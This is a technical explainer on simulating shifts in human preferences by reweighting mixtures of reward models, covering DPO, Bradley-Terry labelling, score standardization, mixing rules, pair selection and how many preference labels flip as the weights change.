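# Simulating changed preferences with reweighted gold reward models

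## What does it mean to shift preferences by reweighting reward models?

Developers usually train language models partly by having people compare pairs of responses, then adjusting the model toward the responses people pick. The finished model reflects those people's priorities. If its later users have different priorities, some of the responses that training made more likely will be worse for them. In a preference shift like this, the prompts and responses stay the same, but the preference between the two responses reverses in some pairs.

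To find out how well a model serves people after their preferences shift, researchers need two sets of preferences that differ in a known way. Collecting both from people is slow and expensive, so some experiments simulate the shift with reward models, which give each response to a prompt a numerical score. The weights on those scores represent a person's priorities, so changing the weights changes the preferences.

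### From comparisons to a trained model

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt $x$ and two responses, the preferred one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The entry records only their order. To get from orders to scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

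$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the model so that its scores make the observed labels as likely as possible under this formula.

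The older way to use a reward model was reinforcement learning: the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting, or reference, model. For any reward $r$, the model that best trades reward against drift has a known form:

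$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). Write $u_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how far training has raised the log-probability of a response above its starting value. The loss is then

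$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred response's probability, relative to the reference, more than it raises the rejected response's. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly affect the parameters most.

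For a given set of prompts and responses, people's preferences affect this formula only through the labels. Swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$ in an entry makes training favor the other response. An experimenter can therefore simulate people with different priorities by relabeling the same prompts and responses.

### The test from start to finish

Take two reward models, $r_1$ for helpfulness and $r_2$ for harmlessness, and combine them into a reward mixture:

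$$r_\alpha(x,y) = \alpha\, r_1(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, r_2(x,y)$$

The weight $\alpha$ on helpfulness lies between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car. Response A gives full instructions and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Response B gives a few general tips, suggests a locksmith, and scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. The mixture gives A a total of $0.2 + 0.7\alpha$ and B a total of $0.8 - 0.3\alpha$, so A leads by $\alpha - 0.6$. The preferred response therefore changes from B to A as $\alpha$ rises above 0.6.

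The experimenter first fixes the training weights, for example at $\alpha = 0.8$. A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.56, so A gets the label "preferred". The experimenter labels every other pair in the dataset the same way, trains a language model on the result with DPO, and freezes it. Changing the weights to $\alpha = 0.3$ gives A a score of 0.41 and B a score of 0.71, which reverses the label for this pair. The frozen model answers a set of prompts, and the mixture scores its answers under the new test weights. Repeating the scoring for many values of $\alpha$ shows how the model's score changes as the simulated priorities move away from those it learned.

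In this example, the response with the higher score is always labeled as preferred. An experimenter could instead draw each label at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Because the score differences here are small, A would then be preferred about 55% of the time at $\alpha = 0.8$ and about 43% at $\alpha = 0.3$.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) used this form of the test in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. In one experiment, the two rewards were a classifier's scores for anger and fear in a text. They labeled the training pairs with a weight of 0.1 on anger and scored the trained models at other weights. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2025) reran the same benchmarks with their own method for comparison.

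### Prompt shift and label noise

A model can also do worse after training for reasons that have nothing to do with changed priorities. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, give a convenient way to keep the causes apart. They split the distribution of preference data into three factors:

$$P(x, v, s) = P(x)\; P(v \mid x)\; P(s \mid x, v)$$

These factors are the probability of a prompt $x$, the probability of a response pair $v$ given the prompt, and the probability of a label $s$ given both. Reweighting the reward models changes only the last factor, while a prompt shift changes the first.

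Rafailov and colleagues ran a small test of prompt shift. They trained a model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts and then gave it news articles. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time on Reddit posts and 36% of the time on news. A later experiment suggests that the shift may not explain all of this drop. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested the same move from Reddit to news with newer models. After training on Reddit preferences with a relative of DPO that learns from single good-or-bad ratings, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 81% on Reddit and 51% on news. Before any such training, its win rates were 45% and 16%, so most of the gap probably reflects the difference between the two tasks and their reference summaries. The shift can also have little effect.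 When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on questions for engineers and tested it on questions about cooking, the win rate went from 64% to 62%.

Experiments like these also don't establish whether preferences stayed the same. People may want different things from a news summary than from a summary of a Reddit post, so changing the prompts may also change the preferences. The reweighting test avoids this problem because the experimenter can compare the two sets of labels on the same pairs.

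Random label noise is harder to separate from preference shift, since it too changes only the labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) defines it as reversing each true preference with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ below one half. Jian and Yang class both noise and differing human preferences as "preference-level shift", which is correct in that both change the factor $P(s \mid x,v)$, but they reverse labels in different patterns. In the running example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a true weight of 0.8, A would win about nine of ten labels, and more labels would make the true order clearer. At a weight of 0.3 without noise, B wins all ten, and no number of labels collected under the old weights would reveal this change. Noise can also reverse any pair, whereas changing $\alpha$ can reverse only pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other more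 harmless.

The two can be hard to tell apart when preferences change while data collection is still under way. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built datasets in which the labels follow a helpfulness reward early on and a safety reward later, with either a sudden switch or a gradual blend in between. Standard DPO gives old and new labels equal weight, so outdated preferences act as noise. Son and colleagues propose discounting older entries, but this requires some data from after the change. The test described here has none, because all the training labels come from the old weights.

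### Why robust training needs such a test

Xu and colleagues expect preferences to differ from the training data because users live in different regions, belong to different demographic groups and follow changing cultural trends. Son and colleagues add that new information can change what people want. There is good evidence that preferences vary between people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that reflected different values, such as traditional religious or secular ones. Choices varied widely within every country. The responses of 21 language models to the same prompts in English clustered in a region that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. The survey measured differences among people at one time, not changes in anyone's preferences. But a model that learned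 from one group and then serves another faces the same mismatch with its training data as a model whose users have changed their preferences.

Robust DPO is a family of training methods meant to guard against shifts in preferences. These methods minimize the worst loss over an ambiguity set, a collection of data distributions close to the training one, instead of the average loss on the training data. An ordinary preference dataset can't be used to test whether this works because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it contains samples from the training distribution and from no other member of the set. Even held-out pairs come from the same people with the same priorities. Reweighting supplies a second distribution, and the experimenter can choose how far it is from the first.

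### Where "gold" reward models come from

Researchers were using reward models in place of people before the reweighting test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when a developer optimizes a language model too hard against an imperfect reward model. At some point the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality declines. Measuring real quality at many points during optimization would have taken a huge number of human labels, partly because the effects are small.

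So the experimenters used a stand-in, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for its InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold-standard" model and treated its score as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The experimenters trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score, which first rose and then fell.

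Rafailov and colleagues used the same method a year later without the name, using a sentiment classifier to label which continuation of a film review was more positive. The gold setup is still in use, on a larger scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300,000 pairs.

A reward model is "gold" only because experimenters decide to treat its scores as true. Gao and colleagues used a single gold model, which imitated human raters imperfectly and never changed. The reweighting test also uses a gold model in place of human raters, but makes it adjustable.

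### Models that are told the new weights

Another line of research also changes the weights after training, but builds "steerable" models, which are told what the weights are. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) attach two small sets of extra parameters to a frozen language model, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. When the model is used, the system blends the two sets in proportion to the weights it is given, with no retraining. A good steerable model's outputs should change a lot when the weights change. On one 9-billion-parameter model, sweeping the weights from one end to the other changed the average helpfulness score by 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for the most responsive comparable method, which puts the weights in the prompt.

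In the robust setting, which is the subject here, the model isn't given that information. One fixed model has to serve every value of $\alpha$, and it does well if its score stays high as the weights change. In the running example, a steerable model could favor A at $\alpha = 0.8$ and B at $\alpha = 0.3$, while a robust one has to fix its balance between them in advance. Suppose it could give only one of the two. If $\alpha$ might take any value, B is the safer choice, because its score never drops below 0.5, while A's can drop to 0.2. If $\alpha$ will stay between 0.5 and 0.9, A is slightly safer, with a worst score of 0.55 against B's 0.53. Robust DPO takes its worst case over the training loss rather than over scores like these, but the result still depends on how large a change one decides to guard against.

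## How are preference labels made from a mixture of reward models?

In the locked-car example, two scores and one weight determined the label. An actual experiment requires more decisions, and most of them affect the labels, so two experimenters who both set $\alpha = 0.8$ can label different responses as preferred in the same pair.

### Where the scores come from

Xu and colleagues, and later Sahu and Wells, took some of their component rewards from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained ArmoRM on absolute ratings instead of comparisons. Each response in their datasets has separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They froze an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B and fitted a linear layer on top to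 predict 19 such ratings, which they call objectives. Some datasets used ratings from 0 to 4 and others from 1 to 10, so they rescaled them all to between 0 and 1.

Five objectives come from the HelpSteer dataset (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) and five from UltraFeedback (helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction following and an overall score). Another five concern computer code, one is safety, and three are general quality scores. Helpfulness appears twice because 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer using one rubric and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback using another. ArmoRM has a second stage that combines the 19 scores into one, but a reweighting test can skip it and mix the separate scores.

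Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, and their second stage subtracts enough of the verbosity score to cancel this correlation. Skipping that stage leaves the separate scores uncorrected, so two objectives with different names may both partly reward length. Moving weight from one to the other would then change less than you would expect from their names.

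An emotion classifier can supply the reward scores with fewer resources. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on short texts to output separate scores for sadness, joy, love, anger and fear. Each output passes through its own logistic function, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The five scores don't have to sum to 1, so a text can score high for both anger and fear. Jian and Yang joined up to three social media posts and merged their labels to get training texts with more than one emotion. Anger and fear are easy to recognize in the outputs, but few users want a chatbot to express more fear, so this setup is more useful for testing the method than for representing anyone's priorities.

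### Putting the scores on one scale

Suppose that, across the pairs in a dataset, the difference between the two responses has a standard deviation of 4 on $r_1$ and 1 on $r_2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a typical difference on $r_1$ adds 2 to the mixture's difference, and a typical difference on $r_2$ adds 0.5. The first reward has four times the influence of the second, as if the weights were 0.8 and 0.2 on rewards with equal spread. In general, if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations, the effective weight on the first reward is

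$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\alpha\, s_1}{\alpha\, s_1 + (1-\alpha)\, s_2}$$

Equal influence would require $\alpha = 0.2$. The mismatch also means that equal changes in $\alpha$ can shift the effective weight by very different amounts. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the effective weight from 0.80 to 0.97, while lowering it to 0.1 moves the effective weight to 0.31. A model could therefore look robust when $\alpha$ is raised only because the preferences hardly changed.

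Real reward models can differ in scale by much more than a factor of four. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with another popular reward model, Skywork, on the same benchmark pairs. On pairs that test helpfulness, the gap between the two responses' scores was about 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. In an equal mixture of the two, ArmoRM would have about 1% of the influence. Developers of image generators run into the same problem when they add rewards. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), two rewards varied on such different scales that the one with the higher variance dominated their weighted sum, which made the weights very hard to tune.

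The usual remedy is to standardize each reward before mixing, by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s$:

$$z = \frac{r - \mu}{s}$$

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies this to each reward separately, so that none dominates because of its scale. Only the division affects labels under a weighted sum, because the same $\mu$ is subtracted for both responses in a pair and cancels when they are compared.

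The experimenter still has to choose which scores to compute $s$ from. Some prompts lead to high scores for every response, which increases a reward's spread over the whole dataset without affecting any label. Two rewards can both have an overall standard deviation of 1 even though the two responses in a pair typically differ by 1 on the first reward and 0.2 on the second. Standardizing by the overall spread would leave the first reward with five times the influence of the second, so it is better to use the spread within pairs.

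The standard deviations should also stay fixed after labeling. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) computes them once, from the starting model's responses, because score statistics fluctuate sharply early in training. In a reweighting test, recomputing them on the trained model's responses would change what $\alpha$ means between labeling and scoring. If training had halved the standard deviation of helpfulness scores, dividing by the new value would double the influence of each point of helpfulness.

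Standardizing the scores is itself a judgment about how much each reward should matter. If nearly all the responses in a dataset are harmless, their harmlessness scores differ only slightly, and dividing by that small spread makes slight differences in harmlessness count as much as large differences in helpfulness. For a similar reason, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids standardizing each reward separately, which would erase the relative sizes of the robot's rewards. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) points out that other methods also have drawbacks, since rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 makes the result sensitive to outliers, and replacing scores with ranks discards the size of the differences.

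### Adding or multiplying

The usual name for the weighted sum used so far is convex mixing. Xu and colleagues also tried geometric mixing, which multiplies the scores after raising each to the power of its weight: $r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{1-\alpha}$. The two rules can disagree at the same $\alpha$. Let response C score 0.9 and 0.1 on the two rewards, and let response D score 0.45 on both. With $\alpha = 0.5$:

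| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Convex | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Response D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

C wins under the convex rule and loses under the geometric one, because a sum lets a high score on one reward make up for a low score on the other, while a product penalizes the low score heavily. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a recommendation system, gives this as its reason for multiplying. C overtakes D at $\alpha = 0.44$ under the convex rule and at $\alpha = 0.68$ under the geometric one, so the two rules produce opposite labels for weights in between. They always agree when one response is better on both rewards.

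Taking logarithms shows how the rules are related:

$$\log\big(r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{1-\alpha}\big) = \alpha \log r_1 + (1-\alpha) \log r_2$$

The logarithm preserves order, so geometric mixing ranks responses exactly as a weighted sum of log scores would. It therefore keeps the assumption that people weigh qualities by adding them up, but replaces the raw scores with their logarithms. Equal ratios between scores then count equally, which can give strange results with a classifier. Fear scores of 0.001 and 0.01 both mean that a text contains almost no fear, yet the step between them counts as much as the step from 0.1 to 1.

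Geometric mixing also needs positive scores, so it can't use standardized ones, many of which are negative. *OneTrans-GSR* rescales each score to the range 0 to 1, then raises any score below a floor of 0.0001 to that floor. The choice of floor can change a label. With equal weights, a response that scores 1 on one reward and 0 on the other gets a geometric score of 0.01 and loses to a response that scores 0.02 on both. With a floor of 0.01, the first response would get 0.1 and win.

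### Turning scores into labels

If the response with the higher mixed score is always labeled as preferred, the size of the gap is lost, and a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 0.8. Sampling the label from a Bradley-Terry model makes it less predictable when the scores are close, as it is with human labelers.

Labels drawn at random depend heavily on the scale of the scores. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mixed scores can differ by at most 1, so the better response wins at most $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of draws. Most gaps are much smaller; in the table above, C leads by 0.05 under the convex rule and would win 51% of draws. Even if one response had rewards of 1 and 0 and the other had 0 and 1, moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 would raise the first response's chance of winning only from 27% to 73%.

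A multiplier $k$ fixes this by changing the probability to $\sigma(k\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in mixed scores. Some papers divide by a "temperature", which is $1/k$. At $k = 0$ the labels are random, and as $k$ grows, the higher-scoring response wins almost every time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, used gold reward models as simulated annotators with $k$ between 0.5 and 10. Between 38% and 5% of the labels were wrong, a range they consider realistic for people. They also note that label quality depends on the multiplier and the spread of the scores together. If the differences follow a normal distribution and $k = 1$, the higher-scoring response wins about 54% of draws when the standard deviation of the differences is 0.2, 67% when it is 1, and 78% when it is 2.

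ArmoRM's score differences are so small that they need a multiplier. Without one, a difference of 0.08 gives the better response only a 52% chance of being preferred. When Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's second stage on comparisons, they included a learned multiplier that started at 100. At that value, a difference of 0.02 gives a probability of 88%.

The label rule also changes what DPO learns. With drawn labels, the loss for a pair is lowest when $\beta\,(u_\theta(y_1) - u_\theta(y_2))$ equals $k\,\Delta r$, so DPO learns only a weak preference from a tiny difference in scores. If the higher score always wins, the loss keeps falling as the model's preference for the winner grows, so no finite preference strength minimizes it. Jian and Yang show that allowing for even a small share of reversed labels restores a finite optimum. Two experiments with the same reward weights but different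 label rules can therefore produce models that differ greatly in how strongly they prefer the winning responses.

An experimenter can also train the model on the reward difference itself instead of a binary label. Sahu and Wells do this by minimizing the squared error between that difference and the change in the two responses' relative log-probability. This preserves the size of each difference, but it also makes the training target depend on the scale of the rewards.

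### Choosing which responses to compare

The simplest way to form a pair is to sample two responses to the same prompt, but they are often about equally good. Sun and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs made from the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and found similar average gaps in quality. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to improve the gold score.

Many experimenters sample several responses, score them with the mixture, and pair the best with the worst. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected score gap is 1.1 standard deviations between two random responses and 2.8 between the best and worst of eight. Jian and Yang used the best and worst of eight and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.02.

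This gives clearer labels, but it makes the pairs themselves depend on the weights. Take four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mixture at $\alpha = 0.8$ | Mixture at $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| G | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| H | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The best and worst responses are E and H at $\alpha = 0.8$, but G and H at $\alpha = 0.2$. Selecting again after the change therefore replaces the pair instead of reversing its label. In the factorization from the previous section, this changes $P(v \mid x)$, the distribution of response pairs, as well as $P(s \mid x, v)$, the distribution of labels. The result is no longer a pure preference shift, and a drop in the model's performance could come from unfamiliar responses.

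Relabeling the original pairs avoids this but can leave a label unchanged when the best response overall changes. At $\alpha = 0.2$, E still beats H by 0.26 to 0.18, even though the best of the four responses has changed from E to G. Selecting for a large gap favors pairs in which one response is better on both rewards, or much better on one and barely worse on the other, and the labels of such pairs tend to stay the same when the weights change.

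A margin filter works in the same direction. Suppose one response scores 0.9 on the first reward and 0.4 on the second, and another scores 0.5 on both. At $\alpha = 0.2$ they tie at 0.50, so the filter drops the pair. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the first response leads by 0.80 to 0.50. The filter therefore removes near-ties before the test begins, and those are the pairs that a small change in the weights can reverse. Relabeling random pairs under each set of weights comes closest to isolating the change in preferences. Jian and Yang describe their test as a change of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.8 but don't say whether they selected the test pairs again or only relabeled them, so it could be either kind of shift.

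### Scoring the trained model

One way to score the trained model is the earlier one, averaging the mixed scores of its own responses. Under convex mixing this average has a simple form. If the model's responses average $m_1$ on the first reward and $m_2$ on the second, its score at any test weight is

$$\alpha\, m_1 + (1-\alpha)\, m_2$$

A fixed model's score is linear in $\alpha$, so apart from sampling error, its scores at the two endpoints determine its score at every other weight. The lines of two different models can cross at most once. A model that averages 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness scores 0.64 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.49 at $\alpha = 0.3$. Some of that drop may occur only because harmlessness scores are lower in general. Comparing two models at the same weight avoids this problem.

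The other way is to measure accuracy on existing pairs, as Jian and Yang do. The experimenter labels test pairs under the test weights and counts how often the model favors the preferred response. With DPO, this usually means checking whether training raised the preferred response's log-probability by more than the rejected one's. If the experimenter draws the test labels at random, even a model that orders every pair correctly will score below 100%.

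The two measures can give conflicting results because accuracy doesn't account for the size of the gaps. A model that correctly orders nine pairs with gaps of 0.02 and misorders one pair with a gap of 0.8 has an accuracy of 90%, although the gap in the misordered pair is larger than the other nine gaps combined.

Accuracy and average reward can also disagree because accuracy measures a change from the starting model, while average reward depends on what the model writes. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 20%, and training changes these to 4% and 10%. The preferred response has become four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, so the pair counts as correct. But the model still writes the rejected response two and a half times as often as the preferred one. Average reward is the more direct measure of how well the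 model would serve people with the new priorities, while accuracy shows whether it has learned to order a given set of responses as they would.

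## How many labels change when the weights change?

The flip rate is the share of response pairs whose preferred response changes when the weights change. A model trained on the old labels faces a large preference shift only if the flip rate is high. The weights alone don't show how large the shift is. When the weight on helpfulness moves from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, the flip rate can be below 10% with some reward models and above 80% with others.

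### When a single pair flips

In the locked-car example, response A led by 0.4 on helpfulness and trailed by 0.6 on harmlessness, and the two responses tied at $\alpha = 0.6$. In general, if one response leads by $a$ on the first reward and trails by $b$ on the second, the mixed scores tie when $\alpha a = (1-\alpha)b$. That gives the pair a tipping point:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

A pair's label flips if the old and new weights lie on opposite sides of its tipping point $\alpha^*$. Otherwise it stays the same, however far the weights move. If one response scores higher on both rewards, the pair has no tipping point and its label never flips. The highest possible flip rate is therefore the share of pairs on which the two rewards disagree.

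Two examples from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) show how widely tipping points vary. In one, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The response that supplies it scores 10.09 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 45.38 points lower on harmlessness, so the tipping point is 0.82. In the other, a user wants help with a phishing website. A refusal that offers guidance on a legitimate alternative scores 16.87 points higher than a plain refusal on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness, so the tipping point is 0.27. Moving $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the label of the second pair, but moving it from 0.3 to 0.8 changes neither label.

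### The flip rate as an angle

A dataset's flip rate is the share of its pairs whose tipping points lie between the old and new weights. It has a simple formula if the score differences are normally distributed. Let $d = (d_1, d_2)$ be the first response's score minus the second's on each of the two rewards, and let $w = (\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ and $w'$ be the old and new weights. The mixture scores the first response higher when $w \cdot d$ is positive, so the label flips when $w \cdot d$ and $w' \cdot d$ have opposite signs.

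The differences have a mean of zero as long as the order of the responses within each pair is random. Their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each difference and the covariance between them. The correlation $\rho$ is positive if the more helpful response also tends to be the more harmless one, and negative if it tends to be the less harmless one. The two mixed differences, $w \cdot d$ and $w' \cdot d$, then have the correlation

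$$c = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w'}{\sqrt{(w^\top \Sigma\, w)\,(w'^\top \Sigma\, w')}}$$

and the flip rate is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

To see why, suppose first that $d_1$ and $d_2$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Plot each pair as the point $(d_1, d_2)$. The cloud of points is round, so every direction from the center is equally likely. The line $w \cdot d = 0$ runs through the center at right angles to $w$ and separates the pairs where the first response wins from those where it loses. Changing the weights rotates this line by $\theta$, the angle between $w$ and $w'$, and the pairs it sweeps over are the ones that flip. They fill two opposite wedges of angle $\theta$, which together cover $2\theta$ of the full $2\pi$, so the share of pairs that flip is $\theta/\pi$.

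If the variances differ or the rewards are correlated, the cloud is an ellipse. Stretching the picture until the cloud is round changes the angle between the weight vectors, and $c$ is the cosine of the new angle. The same argument applies to more than two rewards.

If the variances are equal, changing the weights from $(0.1, 0.9)$ to $(0.9, 0.1)$ gives $c = (0.18 + 0.82\rho)/(0.82 + 0.18\rho)$. The table compares this change with a much smaller one.

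| Correlation $\rho$ | Flip rate, $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6 | Flip rate, $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4% | 17% |
| 0 | 13% | 43% |
| −0.5 | 21% | 60% |
| −0.9 | 46% | 82% |

The small change at a correlation of −0.9 flips more labels than the large change at a correlation of 0. When the correlation is strongly negative and the spreads are equal, a lead on one reward usually comes with a deficit of similar size on the other, so most tipping points are close to 0.5.

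The flip rate counts a near-tie the same as a large gap, but $c$ takes the size of the gap into account. Suppose someone with the new priorities uses the old labels to choose from each pair. Under the normal distribution, their average gain over choosing at random is $c$ times what they would gain from the new labels. For the large change at a correlation of 0.8, the old labels still provide 87% of the possible gain, because most of the 17% that flip are near-ties. At a correlation of 0 they provide 22%, and at −0.5 they are worse than choosing at random.

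### Unequal scales and lopsided scores

The table assumes that both rewards have the same spread. In Nadaf's comparison, the typical reward gap between two responses was about 80 times as large for Skywork as for ArmoRM. If someone mixed those two rewards without standardizing them, and their gaps were uncorrelated, moving Skywork's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 would flip about 3.5% of labels instead of 43%, because Skywork would determine nearly every label at both weights.

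Standardizing corrects the spread of the distribution but not its shape. Harmlessness scores are often far from normally distributed because most responses are harmless. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), one harmlessness reward, a toxic-language classifier, already averaged 0.999 before training. Suppose the two responses are equally harmless in 90% of pairs, and the differences in the other 10% are large enough to make the overall variance equal to that of helpfulness. With a correlation of 0, the formula gives a flip rate of 43% for the large change. But the labels for the 90% can't flip, and about 38% of the rest do, so the true rate is under 4%.

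The formula can also be very accurate. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) measured how often two reward models rank response pairs the same way. On responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, a widely used dialogue dataset, a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model agreed on only 26% of pairs, so moving all the weight from one to the other would flip 74% of the labels. From the rank correlation between the two scores, −0.65, the formula predicts 73%. It comes within half a percentage point of the measured rate for the paper's five other comparisons. This is an easy test, though, because a complete switch depends only on how each reward orders the responses, while at intermediate weights the sizes of the reward differences matter too.

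### Why the weights often matter little

Psychologists and statisticians studied the effect of correlation long before language models, because they had to decide how to weight test scores. The classical result comes from Samuel Wilks's 1938 paper, *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. According to Wainer's summary in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), almost any weighting gives nearly the same predictions if there are enough variables and they are positively correlated.

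This happens because positively correlated scores share a common part, which every weighted average keeps in full, while the parts specific to each score tend to cancel. Take 20 rewards with equal spread, in which every two correlate at 0.5. Moving all the weight from the first ten to the last ten changes every reward's weight, but the old and new mixtures still correlate at 0.91, and 14% of labels flip. If all the weight moved from one reward to another instead, 33% would flip.

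Changing the weights can have little effect on accuracy even with a few uncorrelated variables. Wainer proved that when two uncorrelated predictors have true weights anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, using equal weights instead lowers the share of the outcome's total variance that they explain by only about 2 percentage points on average. This insensitivity is called the "flat maximum" because accuracy barely falls as the weights move away from the best ones. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats it as an advantage because it lets people choose a simple model with little loss of accuracy. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) argues that the weights do not matter because the rank order of candidates stays almost constant.

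"Almost constant" slightly overstates how stable preference labels are. Two mixtures that correlate at 0.95 still disagree on 10% of pairs, and at 0.99 they disagree on 4.5%. Most of these pairs are near-ties, so a selection committee can reasonably ignore them. But this insensitivity to the weights is a problem in a robustness test, since a model may score well under the new weights only because the labels hardly changed.

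McClelland (1978) gave the best reply to the case for equal weights in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. He accepted that if two qualities aren't negatively correlated, an equally weighted score always correlates at 0.71 or more with the correctly weighted one. But he argued that real decisions involve trade-offs, which make the qualities' correlation negative. When the Denver police were choosing handgun ammunition, for example, the bullets' stopping power and their tendency not to cause severe injury correlated at −0.98. Even where the qualities are positively correlated overall, a sensible person first discards any option that is worse than another on both, and among the remaining options more of one quality always means less of the other.

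McClelland estimated that correlations among such options typically lie between −0.7 and −1. At a correlation of −0.93, moving from equal weights to 0.75 and 0.25 would flip about 38% of labels, compared with 15% at 0.

His argument probably applies to language models too. Random samples from a model include bad responses that score low on both rewards, which raises the correlation between the rewards. Among good responses, an increase in helpfulness is more likely to reduce harmlessness. A flip rate measured on ordinary training pairs may therefore understate how much the weights matter in choosing between a model's best responses.

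### Are helpfulness and harmlessness opposed?

The best-known evidence of a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). The researchers collected the comparisons that became HH-RLHF in two parts. For one, workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful one. The researchers then trained reward models on different blends of the two parts, each totalling 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on one part alone did much worse than chance on the other.

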